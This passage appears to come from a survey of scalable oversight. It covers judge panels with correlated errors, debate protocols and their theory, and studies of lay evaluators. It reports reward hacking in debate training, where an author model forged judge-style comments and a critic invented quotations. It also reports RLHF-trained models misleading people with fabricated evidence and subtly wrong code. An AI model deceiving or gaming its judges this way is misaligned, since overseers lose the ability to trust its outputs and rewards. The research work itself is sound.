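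Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They ask two readers about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both readers accept both claims, they must share an error. The check can't catch readers who consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum for the errors they share.

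Adding more readers helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, assembled nine judges from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and estimated how many independent votes they were worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is 2.18. However many judges with that correlation one adds, the total never passes 2.6. This also weakens the argument that model readers are cheap, since each independent vote costs about four judges. The three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different families, and asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

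Most of Kohli's tests asked how one sentence relates to another and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Many items were ambiguous, so some "errors" may be reasonable differences of opinion. But the panel had almost the same number of effective votes, 1.99, on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. Other panels have done no better against their best member. This was true in *SLMJury* (2026), which tried every group of three from its five best small judges, and in the legal study, which took a vote among 15 models.

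| Test | Panel | Panel's accuracy | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 judges | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 judges | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 judges | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| *SLMJury* | Best group of 3 | 89.61% | 89.55% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found that the median score of several judges did not clearly beat the best judge on any of seven test sets. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), juries of mixed model families performed worse than they would have if their judges' errors had been independent. Mixed juries may still beat single-family ones, since judges' errors in all-Qwen3 juries had correlations above 0.94.

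The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to panels, because a developer needs ground truth to know which judge is best. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first test in the table, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average. Panels also dilute habits that their members don't share. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among judges from five families, self-preference fell but didn't disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. The quality of the judges contributed more to this than the variety of families.

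Using a majority vote as the training reward favours flaws that most of the panel misses. If one judge in nine spots a flaw, the other eight outvote it and the author still gets its reward. A developer could require all nine to accept, but that would reject more correct explanations and still let through many errors that the judges share. When Kohli's judges were unanimous on the first test, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

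## Choosing the judge of a debate

A panel member that spots a flaw has only one vote. Debate lets that model explain the flaw and rewards it for convincing the judge. The judge could be much less capable than the debaters, since it has to rule only on the point they end up disputing.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models see a question and each gives an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. After training, the developer can use the first answer without running the debate. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which may hold in some settings and fail in others.

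### Following one line of argument

In a small version of their prime-counting example, Alice, the first debater, says there are 12 primes below 32, when there are 11. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob, her opponent, picks the half he disputes, and she splits that half the same way.

| Range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob disputes |
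|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 12 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 5 | 16–31 |
| 16–31 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 24–31 |
| 24–31 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 24–27 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 26–27 |
| 26–27 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 27 |

Alice's counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so one half must include the extra prime, and Bob chooses that half each time. After five splits they disagree only about whether 27 is prime. The judge has checked five additions and now notices that 3 × 9 = 27, so Alice loses. If she had said 11 and counted each half honestly, Bob would have lost whichever half he chose. A range of about a million numbers would take 20 splits and still end with a single number.

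The judge doesn't need to know how to count primes, but it must get the last step right, and Alice has some control over what that step is. In a range that goes up to 127, she could put her extra prime at 91, which looks prime but isn't. A judge that mistakes 91 for a prime would give her the win, even if it is right about every other number. Bob can still win if the rules let him add that 7 × 13 = 91, because the judge can check a multiplication. The debate therefore has to continue until it reaches a claim that this particular judge gets right.

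The judge also has to wait until the debate ends before ruling. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who ruled as soon as the answer seemed clear might choose Bali, then Alaska, then Bali again, depending on when it stopped listening. Irving and colleagues want the debate to end when one side doesn't expect any further reply to change the judge's mind. They also want a debater to win by refuting a single point, even if the opponent's other points still sound good, because otherwise one line of argument couldn't represent all the others. They suspect that human judges may find this rule unnatural.

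The only experiment with AI debaters in "AI safety via debate" used a judge that words couldn't sway, an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, each arguing for a digit it had named in advance, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules let the debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest program could lose because it couldn't show the judge decisive evidence, such as an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

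### The complexity result and its assumptions

To measure how much a debate could add to a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The yes-or-no questions that such a program can answer alone make up the class P. If a powerful model may give the program one piece of evidence to check, the program can settle the questions in NP. A debate adds replies to the evidence, and the answer to question *q* is yes if

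∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*x*₃ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1.

Alice can choose an opening statement and then answer each of Bob's replies so that, whatever he says, the judge ends up saying yes.

Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of statements in a debate may grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play solves the problem (Theorem 1). PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of P and NP, as well as problems that appear harder, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

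"Optimal play" means that both debaters always find the best statement, however much computation that takes. The theorem also assumes that the judge applies H without error. People and language models make errors, and Irving and colleagues suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits the result. They don't know whether people are above that threshold. The judge must also have some way to confirm the facts that matter. For example, two models can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin.

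### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The assumption of optimal play proved troublesome even with human debaters. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They called these obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but generally can't tell which without finding a factor, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help. Bob beat Alice in the earlier debate because he could count the primes in each half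 himself.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool anyone in practice, because the honest side can explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. But they built less obvious cases for all the physics questions they were studying. The method is to choose a subclaim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about even odds of being true anyway. The debater argues for the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the argument rests on several plausible but false claims, and even the debater may not know which ones are false.

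The judge then hears one debater say that the argument is very probably sound and the other say it must contain a mistake somewhere. If one of a thousand steps is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano started to write out honest arguments and found that the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to favour the right side. They thought this was probably too much to ask.

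Even a judge that never makes a mistake on a single step will approve a flawed argument if nobody can direct it to the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a debated argument only if a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that the honest side can expect to win with limited computation. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

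### Letting the opponent express doubt

Two years later, the same researchers proposed a game in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*).

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
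3. Alice picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Each round compares the probability Bob assigned to a claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its parts. Alice gains in proportion to the mismatch if she predicted its direction, and loses if she got the direction wrong. The last round compares Bob's estimate with the human verdict in the same way.

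Suppose that Alice's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can express this by giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument a 0% chance. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she earns little. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point. An argument whose flaw Alice can't find herself therefore earns her almost nothing.

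Bob could use the same trick against a correct argument, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can make the proof certain to fail. If eight of twelve studies found that a drug works, the majority disappears only if at least two of those eight (a quarter) are wrong, so ρ is 4.

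For a debate with *d* levels of subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results:

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob, needing not much more computation than she does, who holds her average reward to at most the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small error.

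Only completeness depends on stability. If Alice can find only delicate arguments for a true answer, she loses, so the protocol fails by rejecting true answers rather than accepting false ones. With three levels, the guaranteed reward also falls from 1/256 when ρ is 4 to 1/10,000 when ρ is 10, so training on delicate arguments would take far more debates to get any signal.

All of this is theory so far. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by constructing him, but the construction uses the true answers, which nobody has in the cases that matter. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so that number must stay small. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that broke the main theorem, and the July 2026 revision corrects the definition. In prover-estimator debate the opponent no longer has to do an impossible search, but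 the theory still assumes that the human verdict on the final small claim is correct, so the developer can't choose a less reliable judge.

### The first experiments with model judges

Early experiments mostly gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about long passages that only the debaters could read. The researchers made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments at each turn and keeping the one that a separate model preferred. More persuasive debaters led the judge to the right answer more often. In *consultancy*, where a single model argues to the judge with no opponent, a more persuasive model made the judge less accurate.

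In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates. This raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points without using ground truth, while training consultants produced no such gain.

Hiding a passage from the judge is a convenient way to simulate debaters with superior ability, but it makes the judge's task unusually easy. Once a debater has quoted the crucial sentence and a program has confirmed the quotation, the judge has the information it was missing. A quotation helps much less when the judge can't follow a piece of mathematics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that verified quotes and privileged access limit how far these experiments can test debate's theoretical advantages.

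*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant a side at random. Debate also beat a harder baseline, a judge answering alone, when the passage was hidden from the judge, but the results were mixed when the judge and debaters differed only in ability.

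Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how a judge fares as the ability gap grows. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the time. They also gave each model separate ratings as a judge and as a debater. On questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. On another set of questions, ability made little difference to performance in either role.

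Engels and colleagues used these ratings to calculate the chance that a chain of oversight succeeds when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer. In such a chain, each model, once overseen, oversees a slightly stronger one. The chance was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a game of detecting a secret opponent, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape. These chances were lower when the systems involved were stronger. Debate did far better than the others, but a judge choosing at random between two answers would be right half the time. The debaters were also instructed to win but not trained against the judge.

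### A judge that can see everything

By 2026 researchers had much stronger models to test. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) hid nothing from the judge. One copy of a model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. After two further rounds of argument, a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that require inferring a rule from coloured grids.

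The judges were scored by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 for "correct" verdicts and the F1 for "incorrect" ones. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Macro-F1 prevents a judge from scoring well by accepting every solution. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

The last two columns of the table come from a review of the judges' correct verdicts. They show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the debaters said.

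| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
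| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs and made no difference for the other two. Part of the first gain came from the prompt's wording, since the gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

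Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's objection rather than just repeat it. In the two critic-judge pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, within the margin of error, and the judges did much less checking of their own when they had a critic.

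The judge's own ability to solve the problems mattered less. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone but benefited greatly from the critic, whereas gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems alone and didn't benefit. The tasks differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that a judge can be useful on problems it usually can't solve alone.

The two conditions are only a hypothesis, because the experiment covered just five pairs. Both conditions held in the pairs that gained and failed in the pairs that didn't, so the experiment can't separate their effects from each other or from the effect of general ability. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

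*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an updated post by the same researchers from June 2026, added mathematics and reported gains over consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task. One of the new gains is doubtful. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and the critic only reversed that effect. A developer should therefore also compare debate with the judge reading the solution alone. The three original gains remain in that comparison.

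The update also casts doubt on how much the judges were checking. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The two other judges in this analysis also did much worse when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges were largely "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. The high checking rates in the table don't contradict this, because they cover only correct verdicts.

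Copying a better classifier works well as long as the classifier is honest. These critics were free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win. One reader of the post objected that the setup was closer to a grader with extra scaffolding than to a debate. Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique was enough.

### Training both sides against a fixed judge

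*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports the most informative test so far of what happens when the critic does try to win. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers trained an author model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. Their judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they did not update during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself, and the author model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

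The same model learned to play both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who read it and wrote a critique. Each could think privately before writing. The judge read the exchange and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes were in Alice's favor, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for being right.

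| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy declined |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, but that is only two percentage points, and the researchers consider the last column more important. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. A developer without ground truth wouldn't know when to stop training. With a critic, stopping late did much less harm.

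Without a critic, Alice used crude methods. She added comments to her solutions written as if they came from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. She also used an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Bob took part, the impersonation didn't develop, though Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed.

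Some of the difference may arise because Alice had less opportunity to learn the judge's weaknesses in the same number of steps. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A run without a critic at the same reduced learning rate would show how much this mattered.

Bob found weaknesses in the judge too. In preliminary runs without a length limit, his critiques kept growing, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured whoever wrote more. In a commentary on the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The researchers then set Bob a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalised him for exceeding it. All the debate results in the table depend on these limits. At 150 words, Bob was already using bold type and emphatic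 language, and he sometimes dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy held. But a short limit prevents Bob from explaining a subtle error properly.

After training, Bob behaved the same way whether his prompt described him as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions or told him to make the strongest case against Alice. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning, quibbled over the wording of problems and rarely conceded. Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't mind this in principle. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer and say that his honesty is irrelevant, because the developer keeps only Alice's first answer. But they were disappointed by how much of his effort went into writing in capital letters and calling flaws catastrophic.

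### Weakening the judge

The researchers next stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could rarely solve the problems itself. Without a critic, Alice soon learned to exploit this weaker judge. A critique slowed the exploitation, and a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With the rebuttal, Alice's accuracy was nearly as high as it had been with the stronger judge and a single critique.

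Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found the same in preliminary runs with the stronger judge. But the weakened judge was easily swayed by Bob, who had learned to bluff. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question. The rebuttal gave Alice a chance to say that a quotation was false. She also used capital letters and made accusations of her own, so the debates were not very rational, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it heard both sides. An extra turn seems worthwhile when the judge is too weak to catch a lying critic unaided.

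A judge can also be too hard to persuade. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze Alice and trained Bob with the true answers. He learned to tell reasonably well whether her solutions were right, but he improved more slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or its votes too erratic to learn from.

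Part of the difficulty may lie in the question the judge had to answer. It ruled on Alice's final answer, and a solution containing a mistake can still end with the right number. Even after Bob had exposed a real mistake, the judge might have had to solve the whole problem to reach a verdict, which Irving's scheme was meant to avoid. The judge could more easily decide whether the disputed step is valid, but this would sometimes deny a reward to a correct answer with faulty reasoning.

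Kenton, Janzer and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in a similar game on easier mathematics. The author model became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques, and this exploitation of the judge worsened during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve most of those problems, and they suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues restricted how much it could write while reasoning. The two studies also used different models and training methods, so nobody can yet say which difference mattered.

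An author can improve even while its judge gets worse, because the author's incentive depends on the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions. If a persuasive critic lowers those rates to 20% and 5%, the judge rejects most correct solutions, but the author still earns four times as much on average for a correct solution as for an incorrect one.

### What the judge must be able to do

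In a debate, an author that learns to deceive makes the judge accept more incorrect solutions, and a critic that learns to bluff makes it reject more correct ones. For debate to reward truth, the judge has to change its verdict when an objection is sound and keep it when the objection is unfounded, however confident, long or official-looking the text is.

Telling sound objections from false ones is a different skill from solving the problem, and a developer should test for it directly. The developer can take solutions already known to be right or wrong, write a sound objection to each wrong one and a plausible but false objection to each right one, and check whether the judge can tell which objections are sound. If the judge accepts both kinds, it is only as reliable as the critic, and training will teach the critic to exploit that. A judge that ignores both kinds gains nothing from the debate.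 If the judge passes with an untrained critic's objections, the developer still has to repeat the test with critics from later in training, because Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect strong optimisation to find the flaws in any fixed judge unless something in the training counteracts it.

The subject matter limits what even a good judge can do. The judge needs disputes that come down to something it can confirm, such as whether 7 × 13 is 91 or whether Alice wrote the words that Bob attributes to her. Most of the positive results with judges that could see everything come from mathematics, code and logic, where the judge can usually confirm the disputed point. Whether a business plan is wise or an experiment is worth running may depend on many small judgements, none of which settles the matter alone. If those judgements support the conclusion as loosely as the eight favourable drug studies did,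 prover-estimator debate could in theory reward the right answer, but if the conclusion needs every one of them to be true, judging single steps will not be enough.

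## Using people without expertise as the audience

The models that judged debates were mostly substitutes for people. A developer can also ask people directly, and most of them won't be experts. Lay readers are an attractive audience because they are the ones who will act on a medical answer or a tax calculation. An explanation they can't follow doesn't help them, however well a small model could continue it. Lay readers are also easy to find, and an hour of their time costs far less than a doctor's.

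Developers already train models on lay approval through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The author model trains against those predictions because having people read every text in a training run would cost too much. So even in RLHF, the audience during training is a model standing in for people, and its predictions reflect the raters' preferences. If raters tend to like long answers and a confident tone, the predicted rating goes up with both.

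### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how such training affects people's ability to catch mistakes. They used two seven-billion-parameter models, now very old, and two tasks with known answers.

- In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. People had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
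- In the programming task, the model wrote a solution to an algorithmic problem. People had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it on test cases of their own.

The 35 readers were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The ten programming evaluators studied computer science or electronic engineering and knew Python, so only the readers were lay people in the ordinary sense. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

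Wen and colleagues tried two rewards in the reading task. One predicted the preferences of visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots. The other predicted the verdicts of people who had judged similar arguments with no time limit. In the programming task, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on simple tests, writing 2.4 per program on average.

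| Reward in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, untimed verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' own accuracy hardly changed. False acceptance rose just as much when the reward was based on untimed verdicts, although approval rose less. Evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two answers, which is worse than chance.

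According to the evaluators' comments, the trained reading model supported wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with subtle errors about cause and effect. The programming model wrote code that passed the evaluators' tests but was partly wrong. The code was harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results. They found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the three set-ups, they found no support for the original claims.

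The bugs concern how the misleading texts arose. People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, so the study still indicates how much such texts can mislead readers with limited time. But it is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF misleads them this badly.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a different experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language the study tracked became more common on its Marketplace benchmark. On a political neutrality benchmark, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%. The study measured only the language, so it doesn't show how often lay readers would have believed something false.

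### Why a poor explanation can satisfy

People often overestimate how well they understand the way things work, which helps explain why their approval is such a weak check on an explanation. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, cylinder locks and flush toilets, and then to write a step-by-step account of how each one works. After trying to write one, people lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the *illusion of explanatory depth* and found that it was stronger for devices and natural phenomena than for facts, procedures or stories.

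The basic effect held up in 2021, when Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio found that people reported understanding a political policy less well after having to explain how it works. An earlier study had found that explaining a policy also made people's political views more moderate, but Crawford and Ruscio found no such change in three preregistered replications. People can evidently learn that they understand something poorly and still hold their opinion about it just as firmly.

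A reader who reports that an AI's explanation makes sense may be under the same illusion. Asking the reader to reproduce the explanation or apply it to a new case would expose the gap in their understanding, as the writing task did.

The other finding is that irrelevant detail can make explanations more satisfying to novices. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed people good and bad explanations of psychological effects, with or without a remark about the brain that added nothing to the argument. Novices found explanations more satisfying with the remark, especially the bad ones. Students taking an introductory neuroscience course responded in much the same way, but experts did not.

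Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues replicated the effect in 2015. In ten experiments in 2013, Robert Michael and colleagues found little support for a related claim, that pictures of brains make an argument more convincing. Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin's 2024 meta-analysis of 60 experiments found a small effect overall. It was larger for text than for images, and larger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they judged how convincing something was. This is a problem for developers who train on satisfaction ratings, because an author model can easily raise those ratings by adding technical detail, even if the detail is irrelevant to the answer.

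### Trust in explanations of wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested a wide range of such embellishments. They recruited 205 participants from an American university and an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and 30 of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the explanations, and the researchers discarded those that other models had rated least trustworthy.

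In about 65% of cases, people said they had relied on the explanation. Their trust in those cases averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. When they relied on what they already knew, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. Across all ratings, right answers scored about 0.4 points higher, so people could partly tell right from wrong, but the explanations contributed little to this.

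The subject made a large difference.

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

In medicine and business, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones. They did the same on hard questions, where trust averaged 4.73 for wrong answers and 4.53 for right ones. On easy questions, they trusted right answers more, with an average of 4.98 compared with 3.69 for wrong ones. Fan and colleagues treated each rating as independent when comparing subject areas, although every participant gave 40 ratings, so the differences between subject areas are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

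Every explanation combined a way of reasoning, a kind of evidence, a tone and a layout. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject. A neutral tone usually did better than flattery or emotional sympathy. The most trusted explanations therefore resembled ordinary expert writing, which makes them hard to screen out by style.

The study's ranking of particular combinations deserves little weight. The top combination was step-by-step reasoning with citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis, for which wrong answers scored 0.91 points above right ones. Each of the 126 possible combinations had, on average, about 45 ratings for wrong answers and 15 for right ones. Given how widely the ratings varied, the standard error of each gap is around half a point, so chance alone could produce a gap as large as 0.91 among the 126.

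Familiarity with AI did not clearly reduce people's trust in wrong answers in Fan and colleagues' study. Among the three middle groups, which were by far the largest, average trust rose slightly with familiarity, from 4.31 to 4.44 to 4.46. The average was 4.72 for people with no familiarity and 4.21 for those with expert knowledge of AI, though the detailed results give 4.68 and 4.17. These two averages come from about 29 and 145 ratings. Each participant rated 30 wrong answers, so the groups contained roughly one novice and five experts, and the researchers call them underpowered.

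Education had a clearer association, though not quite the one the researchers emphasise. People with bachelor's or master's degrees trusted right answers almost 0.6 points more than wrong ones, compared with about 0.2 points for people without a degree. This was mostly because graduates trusted right answers more, as trust in wrong answers was nearly the same at every level of education.

### Learning whether to trust the author

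Someone who rates the same model many times might learn how reliable it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each and could change their answers.

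The adviser was GPT-4.5, except in the last experiment, which used GPT-5. The researchers told it which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer in the helpful condition and the wrong answer in the unhelpful condition. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often it persuaded the participant.

| Experiment and final question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
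|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students), unsure of the answer | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students), unsure of the answer | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (203 students), confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (same group), confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the adviser's influence. In the second experiment, people's confidence moved 46 points towards the helpful adviser's answer and 45 points towards the unhelpful one's. With feedback, the shifts in the first experiment were 48 and 19 points. Even then, people followed the unhelpful adviser more often than the roughly 40% expected by chance for participants that uncertain, though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 in a survey afterwards.

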